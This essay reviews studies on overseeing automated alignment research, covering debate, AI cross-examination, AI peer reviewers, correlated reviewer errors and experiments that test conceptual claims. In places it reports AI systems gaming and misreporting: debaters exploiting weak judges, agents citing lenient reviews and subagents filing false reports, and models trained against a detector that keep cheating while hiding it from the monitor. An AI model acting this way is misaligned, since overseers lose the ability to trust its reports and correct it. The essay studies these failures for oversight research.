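Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants chatted with an OpenAI model that got exactly three of the four right. Half first read a model's arguments for both possible answers, which is roughly a debate with one turn each. This half scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, and the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. But when the OpenAI model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison,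 so it needs repeating.

Someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 75 per cent, more than either group, with a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent.

The other study tested whether more time and effort would help. A group of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those given the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73 per cent.

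After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any of the model's claims counted it as support for the conclusion. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what people already believe. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't get rid of it.

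Ideally, the judge in a debate would not know which side the model favours. This is hard to arrange for a research paper, which normally states its conclusion in the abstract. Even a judge who hasn't read the paper may guess what a capable model would conclude, and lean towards that conclusion before the debate starts.

### A critic for a weak judge

Developers may want to use debate verdicts as rewards in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model judge a stronger one more accurately.

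One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The judge could see the problem and the solution throughout. The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A program could mark the solutions to all of them.

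They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 70 per cent on accuracy but only 41 per cent on macro-F1.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
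| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where it helped, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The benefit depended partly on the prompt's wording. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3.

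Elasky and colleagues think debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once a critic was present, treating its disagreement as one more opinion. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings.

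Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so one critique provided nearly all of the benefit. This is evidence against the idea that debate works by gradually narrowing a dispute, at least on these tasks. A critic can give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can check it immediately. Later rounds might matter more when the first objection is hard to assess, or when the debaters are being trained.

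Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that other teams have started doing so. One team improved a model's mathematical reasoning with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another found that training with debate led to less cheating than ordinary training on AI feedback.

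### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters with fixed positions have to keep arguing even when one has been persuaded. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested letting them change their answers. Two different models identify the main point on which they disagree, discuss it for up to five turns, and at each turn either keep their answer or adopt the other's. A weak judge then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

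The team tested this on 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only those where exactly one of the two models had the right answer. The averages for two weak judges were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 64.6% |

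Debate did no better than choosing between the two models' answers at random. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons but did slightly worse than always trusting the better model. In a separate test with several judges, collaboration helped the weakest most, while stronger judges did better with debate.

The judge contributed very little to the collaborative method. The models agreed on an answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, rejected only 2 of 607 agreed answers. Its accuracy on each set of questions implies that more than 200 of those answers were wrong, so it accepted about 99 per cent or more of the wrong answers on which the models agreed.

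Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps. They assume the models are generally trying to get the answer right, and acknowledge that dishonest models would defeat both methods. In conceptual research, the judge usually has no other way to check the answer, so this method mostly measures whether two models can agree. It could still help people find the point in dispute, if they then examine it themselves.

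### People gained more than weaker models

Carro and colleagues used the same material to test debate on people and models. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The 507 human judges were split between several versions of the experiment.

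In the main debate condition, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 1.0).

Of the 92 people in the debate group, 53 ended up with the right answer, and guessing could easily have produced that many. The group also happened to start below 50 per cent, so some of its gain may have come from people guessing again. The consultancy group had 80 people, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be chance. The consultant, like the debaters, argued for assigned answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate works better than a model that chooses its own side.

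Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different part of the topic they had just seen debated. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it. The team reads this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the corrected p-value is 1.0, so the difference is not evidence of a gain.

Some ways of using the verdicts looked more promising. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Individual judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right three times in four, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. A developer could accept only these confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

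Weaker models showed mixed results. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of these models started far ahead of the people, so they had less room to improve.

The team also told models to hold a false general belief about the topic, to imitate a misinformed judge. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13 per cent of answers right before debate and 8 per cent afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. These results conflict with those of Rahman and colleagues, whose model judges did about as well as people after debate, and better when given human-like backgrounds. But in that study GPT-4o was often both judge and debater, so the judge wasn't weaker than the debaters.

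### How much wrong work would debate let through?

Suppose a judge assesses the 100 drafts in the earlier example, of which 10 are sound, as accurately as Rahman and colleagues' participants judged claims about COVID-19.

| Method | Sound drafts accepted | Unsound drafts accepted | Sound share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6 | 33 | 16% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 56 | 13% |
| Debate | 7 | 27 | 21% |

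With debate, judges accept about half as many unsound drafts as with consultancy, but four in five accepted drafts would still be wrong. These judges were members of the public and the debaters were an older model, so the figures show only how much difference debate might make. The best available estimate of debate's benefit compared with a model that chooses its own answer is the reduction of 7 to 10 points that Elasky and colleagues found in three of their five pairings. Only one unplanned comparison tests debate against this stronger baseline with human judges.

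All of these accuracy figures come from stand-in tasks, whose answers the experimenters knew. Such tasks probably make debate look better than it would be on conceptual research, because the honest debater can usually cite firm evidence, such as a journal article or a failed test. In the debate about how honesty generalises, neither side has evidence of that kind. Carro and colleagues have also run debates on subjective questions, but those questions have no right answers, so the debates can't be used to measure a false acceptance rate.

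Rated critiques of philosophical arguments offer a closer test. Experts agree almost completely that some of these critiques fail, including the objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs that Claude Opus 4 rated 0.9. Researchers could have two copies of a model debate such a critique, one defending it and one attacking it, before judges with no training in philosophy. They could mix in critiques that experts agree succeed, and show the same critiques to a second group of judges who hear from only one model, which argues for whichever side it chooses. Comparing the share of failed critiques that each group accepts would be the first direct measurement of whether debate helps people judge conceptual work.

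## Do other models catch errors that the author model misses?

In cross-examination, a second model questions the one that wrote the work, looks for contradictions and unsupported steps, and reports them to a person. Unlike a critic in a debate, which is rewarded for beating an opponent, it doesn't have to argue for either side.

### How one model can question another

Suppose an agent reports that a new model is unlikely to have a hidden goal because it behaved honestly in 200 test scenarios. The examiner first asks the agent which step in its argument would most weaken the conclusion if it were wrong. The agent answers that it is the claim that the new model never realised it was being tested.

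In a separate session, the examiner gives a fresh copy of the author the same logs, but not the earlier answer. The examiner asks how often the new model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and the copy counts 60 transcripts out of 200, which contradicts the earlier answer. If the examiner had asked both questions in the same session, the author could have avoided the contradiction by adding a caveat to its first answer. The examiner then sends a person the crucial step, the conflicting answers and the 60 transcripts. The person only has to read some of the transcripts and decide which answer is right.

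Self-review is a weaker check than questioning by a separate examiner. In self-review, a copy of the author model grades the finished text. That copy probably shares the author's assumptions and often sees only what the author included. An examiner makes the author answer questions it might otherwise have avoided. Unlike a debater assigned to one side, an examiner can also finish without objecting.

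Questioning can work, as when Greenblatt's agent admitted to skipping work, but he already had some idea of what to ask. Separate sessions also can't expose a false belief that every copy of the author model holds, because all the answers will agree. Some contradictions have harmless causes, such as a fresh copy misreading a log, so the examiner should show the author model both conflicting answers and include its explanation in the report.

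### Correct until someone shows otherwise

Other models can also test answers to questions that have no answer key. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called critique-resilient benchmarking, in which an answer counts as correct if no critic can show it is wrong. The critic has to point to a "witness", such as a counterexample or a mistaken line of algebra, which someone can check without understanding the whole answer.

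One model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for faults in both, and a single successful critique removes the question. If the question survives, the other models answer it, and its author must accept or criticise each answer. A critic can claim that an answer is wrong, that the question is badly posed, or that the answer omits too much for anyone to check it. The two sides may argue for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved in the dispute vote. If they don't all agree, a person decides that claim.

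The rule against omitting too much would also suit research reports. Readers often give the benefit of the doubt to an argument they can't follow, but under this rule such an argument fails.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 attempted answers. Human adjudicators spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The ranking of the models agreed well with their results in three mathematics contests with known answers (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). The ranking hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the group, replaced the human adjudicators. This is good evidence that a weak judge can settle narrow claims about work it couldn't have produced.

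To calculate the ranking, the team assumed that

chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β* − *θ*)),

where *β* is the strength of the answering model and *θ* is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if *β* is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent. The team considered giving critics a separate score but abandoned the idea. When an answer survives, the results can't show whether the question was easy or the critic missed an error.

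A good ranking doesn't remove this uncertainty for someone deciding whether to accept a single piece of research. Marro and colleagues looked at 3,779 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question, in which nobody had shown either answer to be wrong. A newer model, GPT-5.4, judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2 per cent). If it was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 2.1 per cent of the answers are wrong, counting an answer once for every pair it appears in.

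The rate was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs of leading models. The team suggests that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but leading models would also agree if they all made the same mistake.

The method works best in fields where most errors have a witness. Marro and colleagues warn against extending it to other fields and say it is an open question whether it applies to subjects such as ethics and policy. Much conceptual alignment research has the same difficulty. A critic can easily say that a safety argument ignores some possibility, but the adjudicator must then decide how likely that possibility is, which may be as hard as judging the whole argument.

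### About fifteen reviews and no acceptance

The agents in the shadow evaluations received a lot of criticism from AI reviewers. Each agent could call a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the subagent never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to use three outside reviewing tools.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were much less positive, but both agents gave too much weight to the lenient verdict and cited it in their final reports. One agent never used its paid credit for the tool that Kirgis and colleagues considered the strongest. An author model should therefore not choose its own reviewers or decide which reviews a person sees.

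The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main objections. One expert complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five personality traits, and the agent made the same criticism in its final self-review. On the other paper, the expert and the AI reviewer both objected that a few failed attempts did not show that the task was impossible. But the AI reviews listed these serious faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The AI reviewers' overall verdict was usually "weak reject", while the experts had no doubt that the papers should be rejected.

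*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of authors and reviewers at AAAI 2026, a large conference that provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to make technical errors. An examiner might rank faults better if it had to name the step the conclusion depends on and say which objections affect that step. Researchers could test this on the same papers.

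The self-reviewer rejected every draft, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise bad work, because a program that rejected every paper without reading it would have had the same record. The reviews also covered successive drafts of only two papers, which kept their main faults throughout. The 95 per cent upper limit on the reviewer's false acceptance rate would be 18 per cent if the drafts counted as fifteen separate papers, but it is 78 per cent, as it was for the experts, if they count as two. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how accurate the reviewer was, because it was never given a good paper.

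Kirgis and colleagues could learn more by giving the same reviewer the human papers on the same two questions, in the same format and without saying who wrote them. If the reviewer rejected those too, its verdicts would be useless for choosing between papers, and also as a reward in training, because every draft would get the same score.

### Can AI reviewers find planted errors?

A better test gives the reviewer two versions of the same paper, only one of them flawed. A reviewer that accepts or rejects everything will treat both versions alike. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran this test on nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

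A language model edited each paper to break the link between the evidence and the conclusions, leaving the rest alone. One kind of edit turned a correlation into a causal claim. Another added an improvement that no experiment had measured. A third weakened a result but kept the conclusion that depended on it. Harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British, served as a comparison.

On average, the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. A competent reviewer should have given the flawed versions lower scores, made fewer positive comments and said more about soundness. Some edits may have been too small to matter, and a reviewer may notice an error without mentioning it. But these errors were unusually easy to check because the evidence against each claim was in the same paper.

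Reviewers that investigate more actively do somewhat better. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to keep a log of the paper's claims, open questions and notes while it reads. If the introduction includes a claim of good results "across domains", for instance, the model records it as unverified, looks for the experiments, and marks it as weak if they cover only one domain. Every strength and weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log.

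ProReviewer found 27 per cent of a set of planted logical errors, and the best competing system found 21 per cent. Yet human evaluators preferred ProReviewer's reviews to those of every competing system on three of four measures of quality. Zhang and colleagues separate usefulness from error detection in their survey of how researchers evaluate automated research, because a review can be useful to an author and still miss a known error. Someone deciding whether to accept the work needs to know about such errors.

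The log resembles the report that a cross-examiner would send to a person, although ProReviewer questions only the text, not its author. In a human audit, 98.3 per cent of the review's points followed from the entries they cited, but only 87.2 per cent of those entries were faithful to the paper. If such mistakes are independent, about one in three points that cite three entries would rely on at least one that misreports the paper. A person would have to check the entries against the paper before acting on them.

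AI reviewers can also be very easy to deceive. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of three OpenAI models gave passing scores to up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers, or 67 per cent at a stricter threshold. The reviewers often passed papers even after questioning their integrity, so a person who saw only the average score would not learn about those doubts.

Even a correct rejection can mislead if the reviewer gives the wrong reason. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 of 100 flawed papers but names the real flaw in only 40 of them. The researchers who wrote the other 40 will fix whatever the reviewer complained about and resubmit papers that are still wrong but have one fewer visible fault. Measuring how often reviewers find the real flaw requires knowing where the errors are. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains long solutions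 in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors.

Recchia and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which William Saunders and colleagues had a model write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. Critiquing summaries is much simpler than judging research, but the experiment tested AI reviewers in the role that seems to suit them best, suggesting faults for a person to check.

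### Do models favour text like their own?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or similar writing, more highly than the content deserves. It would be a serious problem for automated research, because models would write most of the papers as well as review them.

In a possibly related study, Baumann and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A model then rewrote the papers, and the same agents reviewed the new versions. The rewriting was meant to leave the science unchanged, but scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The agents had already scored the original papers higher than human reviewers did, with averages of 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from the humans.

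The increase shows that rewording a paper can raise its score without improving the research, but it does not directly test self-preference. The rewritten papers may have scored higher because they were clearer. The model that rewrote them had also seen an AI review of the original, so it could address the reviewer's complaints.

To isolate self-preference, researchers would need to have several models and people write up the same results, then have each model judge every version. Suppose model A rates its own versions one point above model B's. If experts who don't know who wrote each version rate A's 0.3 points higher, the other 0.7 points are self-preference. Model C might also overrate A's versions, perhaps because it learned from similar text. In that case, using C to review A's work would not remove the bias.

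### When reviewers miss the same flaws

A second reviewer is useful if it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. More generally, let *m* be the share that each one misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always miss the same flaws. Then

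share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same flaw in 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent, of cases. The second reviewer still helps, but the share of flaws missed by both is three times the 4 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent.

Adding more reviewers may hardly improve on this. These figures could arise if no model can detect 11 per cent of flaws and each model independently misses a tenth of the rest. Ten reviewers would then still miss 11 per cent. If all their mistakes were independent, and each reviewer missed 20 per cent of flaws, all ten would miss the same flaw only about once in ten million.

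The earlier example of 100 drafts, 10 of them sound, shows how much this matters. One reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound drafts and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. The table compares this reviewer with a rule that accepts a draft only if two such reviewers approve it. It assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are equally correlated on sound and unsound drafts.

| Reviewers | Sound drafts accepted | Unsound drafts accepted | Sound share of accepted drafts |
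|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0 | 18.0 | 33% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 44% |
| Two, independent | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% |

None of these studies measured how correlated AI reviewers' misses are, but Baumann and colleagues report indirect evidence. Their AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. The reviewers' judgements were not independent even though they ran on models from different developers. Some agreement is desirable, because good reviewers should agree about good papers, and noise in human scores lowers their correlation with anything else. Even so, AI reviewers seem to respond to something that people mostly don't.

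The written reviews also overlapped. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 on a measure of similarity in wording and meaning, where 1 is the maximum, and human reviews averaged 0.81. The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, where a second opinion should be most useful.

The ideas that models propose also provide indirect evidence. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models the earlier work that probably led to each of 11,683 published papers. They tested nine models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Depending on the model, 47 to 64 per cent of the ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the ideas in the human papers.

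If models from five families look for the same kind of opportunity, they may also miss the same kind of objection. But coming up with ideas is a different task from finding errors. The human ideas also came from finished papers, so the comparison leaves out ideas that people considered and dropped. A model assigned the labels, although it agreed well with two authors on a sample.

### Rewarding reviewers for predicting one another

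Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. It rewards a reviewer whose report helps predict what another reviewer will say. The idea is that two reviewers who read the same paper carefully will tend to notice the same faults, so one careful report helps predict the other.

For example, suppose half of all drafts are flawed, and each reviewer independently reports a flaw in 80 per cent of the flawed drafts and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Before either reviewer reports, the chance that reviewer B will report a flaw is 45 per cent. If reviewer A honestly reports one, that chance rises to 72 per cent, and if A honestly reports none, it falls to 23 per cent. A random report wouldn't change the prediction, so it would earn nothing. Reporting the opposite of what A saw would make the prediction worse, so A would lose by it.

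But the same rule can reward reviewers for sharing a superficial habit. Suppose A and B both object to every draft that lacks a certain kind of table, whether or not the draft is sound, and half of the drafts lack one. A's report then predicts B's perfectly. A common version of the rule scores each report by how many bits of information it gives about the other report. Under that version, reviewers with this habit would average 1 bit per draft, compared with about 0.18 bits if they looked carefully for flaws.

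Baumann and colleagues' scores suggest that this is a danger. If AI reviewers agree with one another much more than with people, a peer-prediction reward based only on other models will favour whatever the models have in common. One remedy would be to have experts review a random sample of drafts and reward the models for predicting the experts' reports, without telling the models which drafts are in the sample. The models would then copy the experts' mistakes too, but they could not earn the reward by agreeing only with one another. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in drafts and checking whether the reviewers that earn the highest rewards also find the most errors.

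### How different must the examiner be?

A weaker model can be the better second reviewer if its mistakes differ from the main reviewer's. Suppose the main reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws. A strong model from the same family misses 15 per cent, and its misses correlate at 0.7 with the main reviewer's. A weaker model from another family misses 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.1. Pairing the main reviewer with the stronger model would leave about 13 per cent of flaws missed by both, compared with about 8 per cent for the weaker model.

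In the earlier example, a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent would make nine in ten accepted drafts sound. Neither pair comes near that rate. Two reviewers who each let through 10 per cent of unsound drafts would reach it only if their mistakes were independent. If each let through 5 per cent, the correlation between their mistakes would have to be below about 0.16.

Using an examiner model from another developer is a sensible start, but the examiner's access to the project may matter more. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent caught five false reports from subagents running on the same model as itself, but it could inspect the project directly. A reviewer from a different model family that saw only the finished paper might have caught none of them. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the count excludes any errors that both the agent and the experimenters missed. A purely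 conceptual argument may have no logs to inspect, so the examiner would depend more on questioning the author model and on having been trained differently.

Developers can measure how much two examiners' misses overlap by giving the second examiner only the flaws the first one missed. If each examiner misses 20 per cent of all flaws, the second should miss 20 per cent of this subset when their misses are independent, and 60 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A set of 300 flawed arguments would leave about 60 that the first examiner missed, which is enough to tell these two cases apart.

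Until someone makes such measurements, an AI examiner's approval should count for very little. Suppose an examiner finds 27 per cent of serious flaws, the share of planted flaws that ProReviewer found, and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound drafts. If 10 per cent of all drafts are sound, a draft it does not object to has only a 12 per cent chance of being sound. A specific objection is more useful, because a person can check it and reject the draft if the objection is right.

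## What can later experiments settle?

A person can check some objections by rereading the work, but when an objection depends on how a model would behave, an experiment may be the only way to settle it.

### Turning a claim into a test

Before running an experiment to test a conceptual claim, researchers should write down what the claim predicts, what a rival view predicts, and which result would count against the claim. Otherwise, a persuasive author can usually make the claim fit any result afterwards.

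Suppose a model cheats on coding tasks and often mentions this in its written reasoning. Its developers consider penalising it in training whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. One view is that the model will stop cheating, because it can't cheat without planning to. The rival view is that it will carry on cheating and stop mentioning it. With invented numbers, the predictions for 100 tasks might be:

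| | Tasks where the model cheats | Tasks where it mentions cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 35 |
| After training, if it removes the cheating | 5 | 2 |
| After training, if it hides the cheating | 38 | 2 |

Both views predict that the mentions will almost disappear, so counting mentions can't distinguish between them. Researchers have to count the cheating itself without relying on the model's reasoning, for example by inspecting the code. If the model still cheats on about 38 tasks, that is evidence against the first view. If it cheats on about 5, that is evidence against the second, and if it cheats on 20, that would suggest each is partly right.

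How far a result should change a judge's mind depends on how much more likely it is on one view than on the other:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if the rival is true).

Suppose the judge starts with even odds on whether training hides cheating or removes it, and thinks continued cheating has a 90 per cent chance if training hides it and a 10 per cent chance if training removes it. Seeing continued cheating moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of hiding. A fall in mentions of cheating is equally likely either way, so seeing one leaves the odds even.

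Bowen Baker and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, and the cheating continued but was hidden from the detector. Their result doesn't establish the broader claim that fixing whatever a safety test detects always just hides the problem. Carlsmith points out that training a model against a detector is different from using the detector only to check the finished model. To test the broader claim, researchers would need to train several models without the detector, keep the one that scores best on it, and then measure the bad behaviour another way.

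### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

Experiments can also show how well experts judge ideas from written proposals. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which 49 researchers and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals blind and scored the AI's ideas higher.

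For the new study, 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing who or what had written it. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews, with four or five for each project. The average scores out of 10 were:

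| Measure | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea. Worse execution of the AI ideas is also unlikely to explain the difference, because reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

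It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas turned out better. The human ideas scored higher after execution on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Most became significant when they counted each review separately, but several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence.

The written comments help explain why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Reviewers of the executed projects could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some AI proposals had also included more work than anyone could finish in three months. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages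 rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out had a model rate them instead. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

Even within each group, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated on most measures, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Before execution, the AI ideas scored 1.2 points higher on average for expected effectiveness, so someone choosing projects by that score would have favored them. That advantage disappeared once people had carried out the projects.

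The study covers only prompting methods, and its AI ideas came from a model that is now old. A newer model's ideas might hold up better when tested. But the result shows that an AI system can impress experts more than people do without being better at producing ideas that work. In conceptual research, reviewers have to rely on the kind of rating that failed here, because nobody can carry out the idea and score it again.

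Revising a proposal without testing it may add to the problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of the version the authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up related work did not prevent this. Nobody ran the rewrites, so some of those ten may have been better. Li and Chen propose judging the history of an idea as well as its final text, including which result or paper led to each change. A reviewer could then see whether a revision came from evidence or from an attempt to make the proposal sound better.

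### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Testing works best when a measure already exists. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) ran five agents in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of the ten alignment failures described earlier. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score on several public benchmarks, and tried again.

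The agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure, so the best score probably overstates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically had a random error of about 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. Separating real improvements from lucky scores requires further tests.

Chen and colleagues ran three later experiments. They first tried the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and kept the method that did best for each failure. They then tested the trained model with Petri, an automated audit. This was a more independent check than the benchmark because they had not used Petri to choose the methods. Finally, they applied the same methods to larger models.

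| Failure | Share of gap to a perfect score closed | Size of larger model relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
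| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

The percentages Chen and colleagues give are for the benchmarks the agents were optimising, so they may include some luck. But the chosen methods also beat the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison, and the gains carried over to larger models, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The extra tests also showed that gains did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark.

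The tests were weaker at detecting side effects. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check reliably detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so a model could pass it despite losing some ability.

The study also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the people.

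The comparison favored the agents. They saw their scores and revised their methods, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The team also compared the best of about 150 agent methods with a handful of human ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents needed only a small improvement to win. A fairer test would let researchers see their scores and revise too. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the measures and refining the methods that agents find.

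Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that agents needed little guidance about methods, but people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. People also chose the score in the earlier weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues.

A test also stops being independent once agents optimise against it. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on Petri, close to the 72 per cent of the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so it would take a different audit to find out how much of the improvement was real.

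### Can experiments make conceptual work safer to automate?

Carlsmith thinks experiments can help people judge work that no experiment can test directly. He argues that developers can automate empirical alignment research first, because it is easier to evaluate. They could then use large amounts of that empirical research to improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

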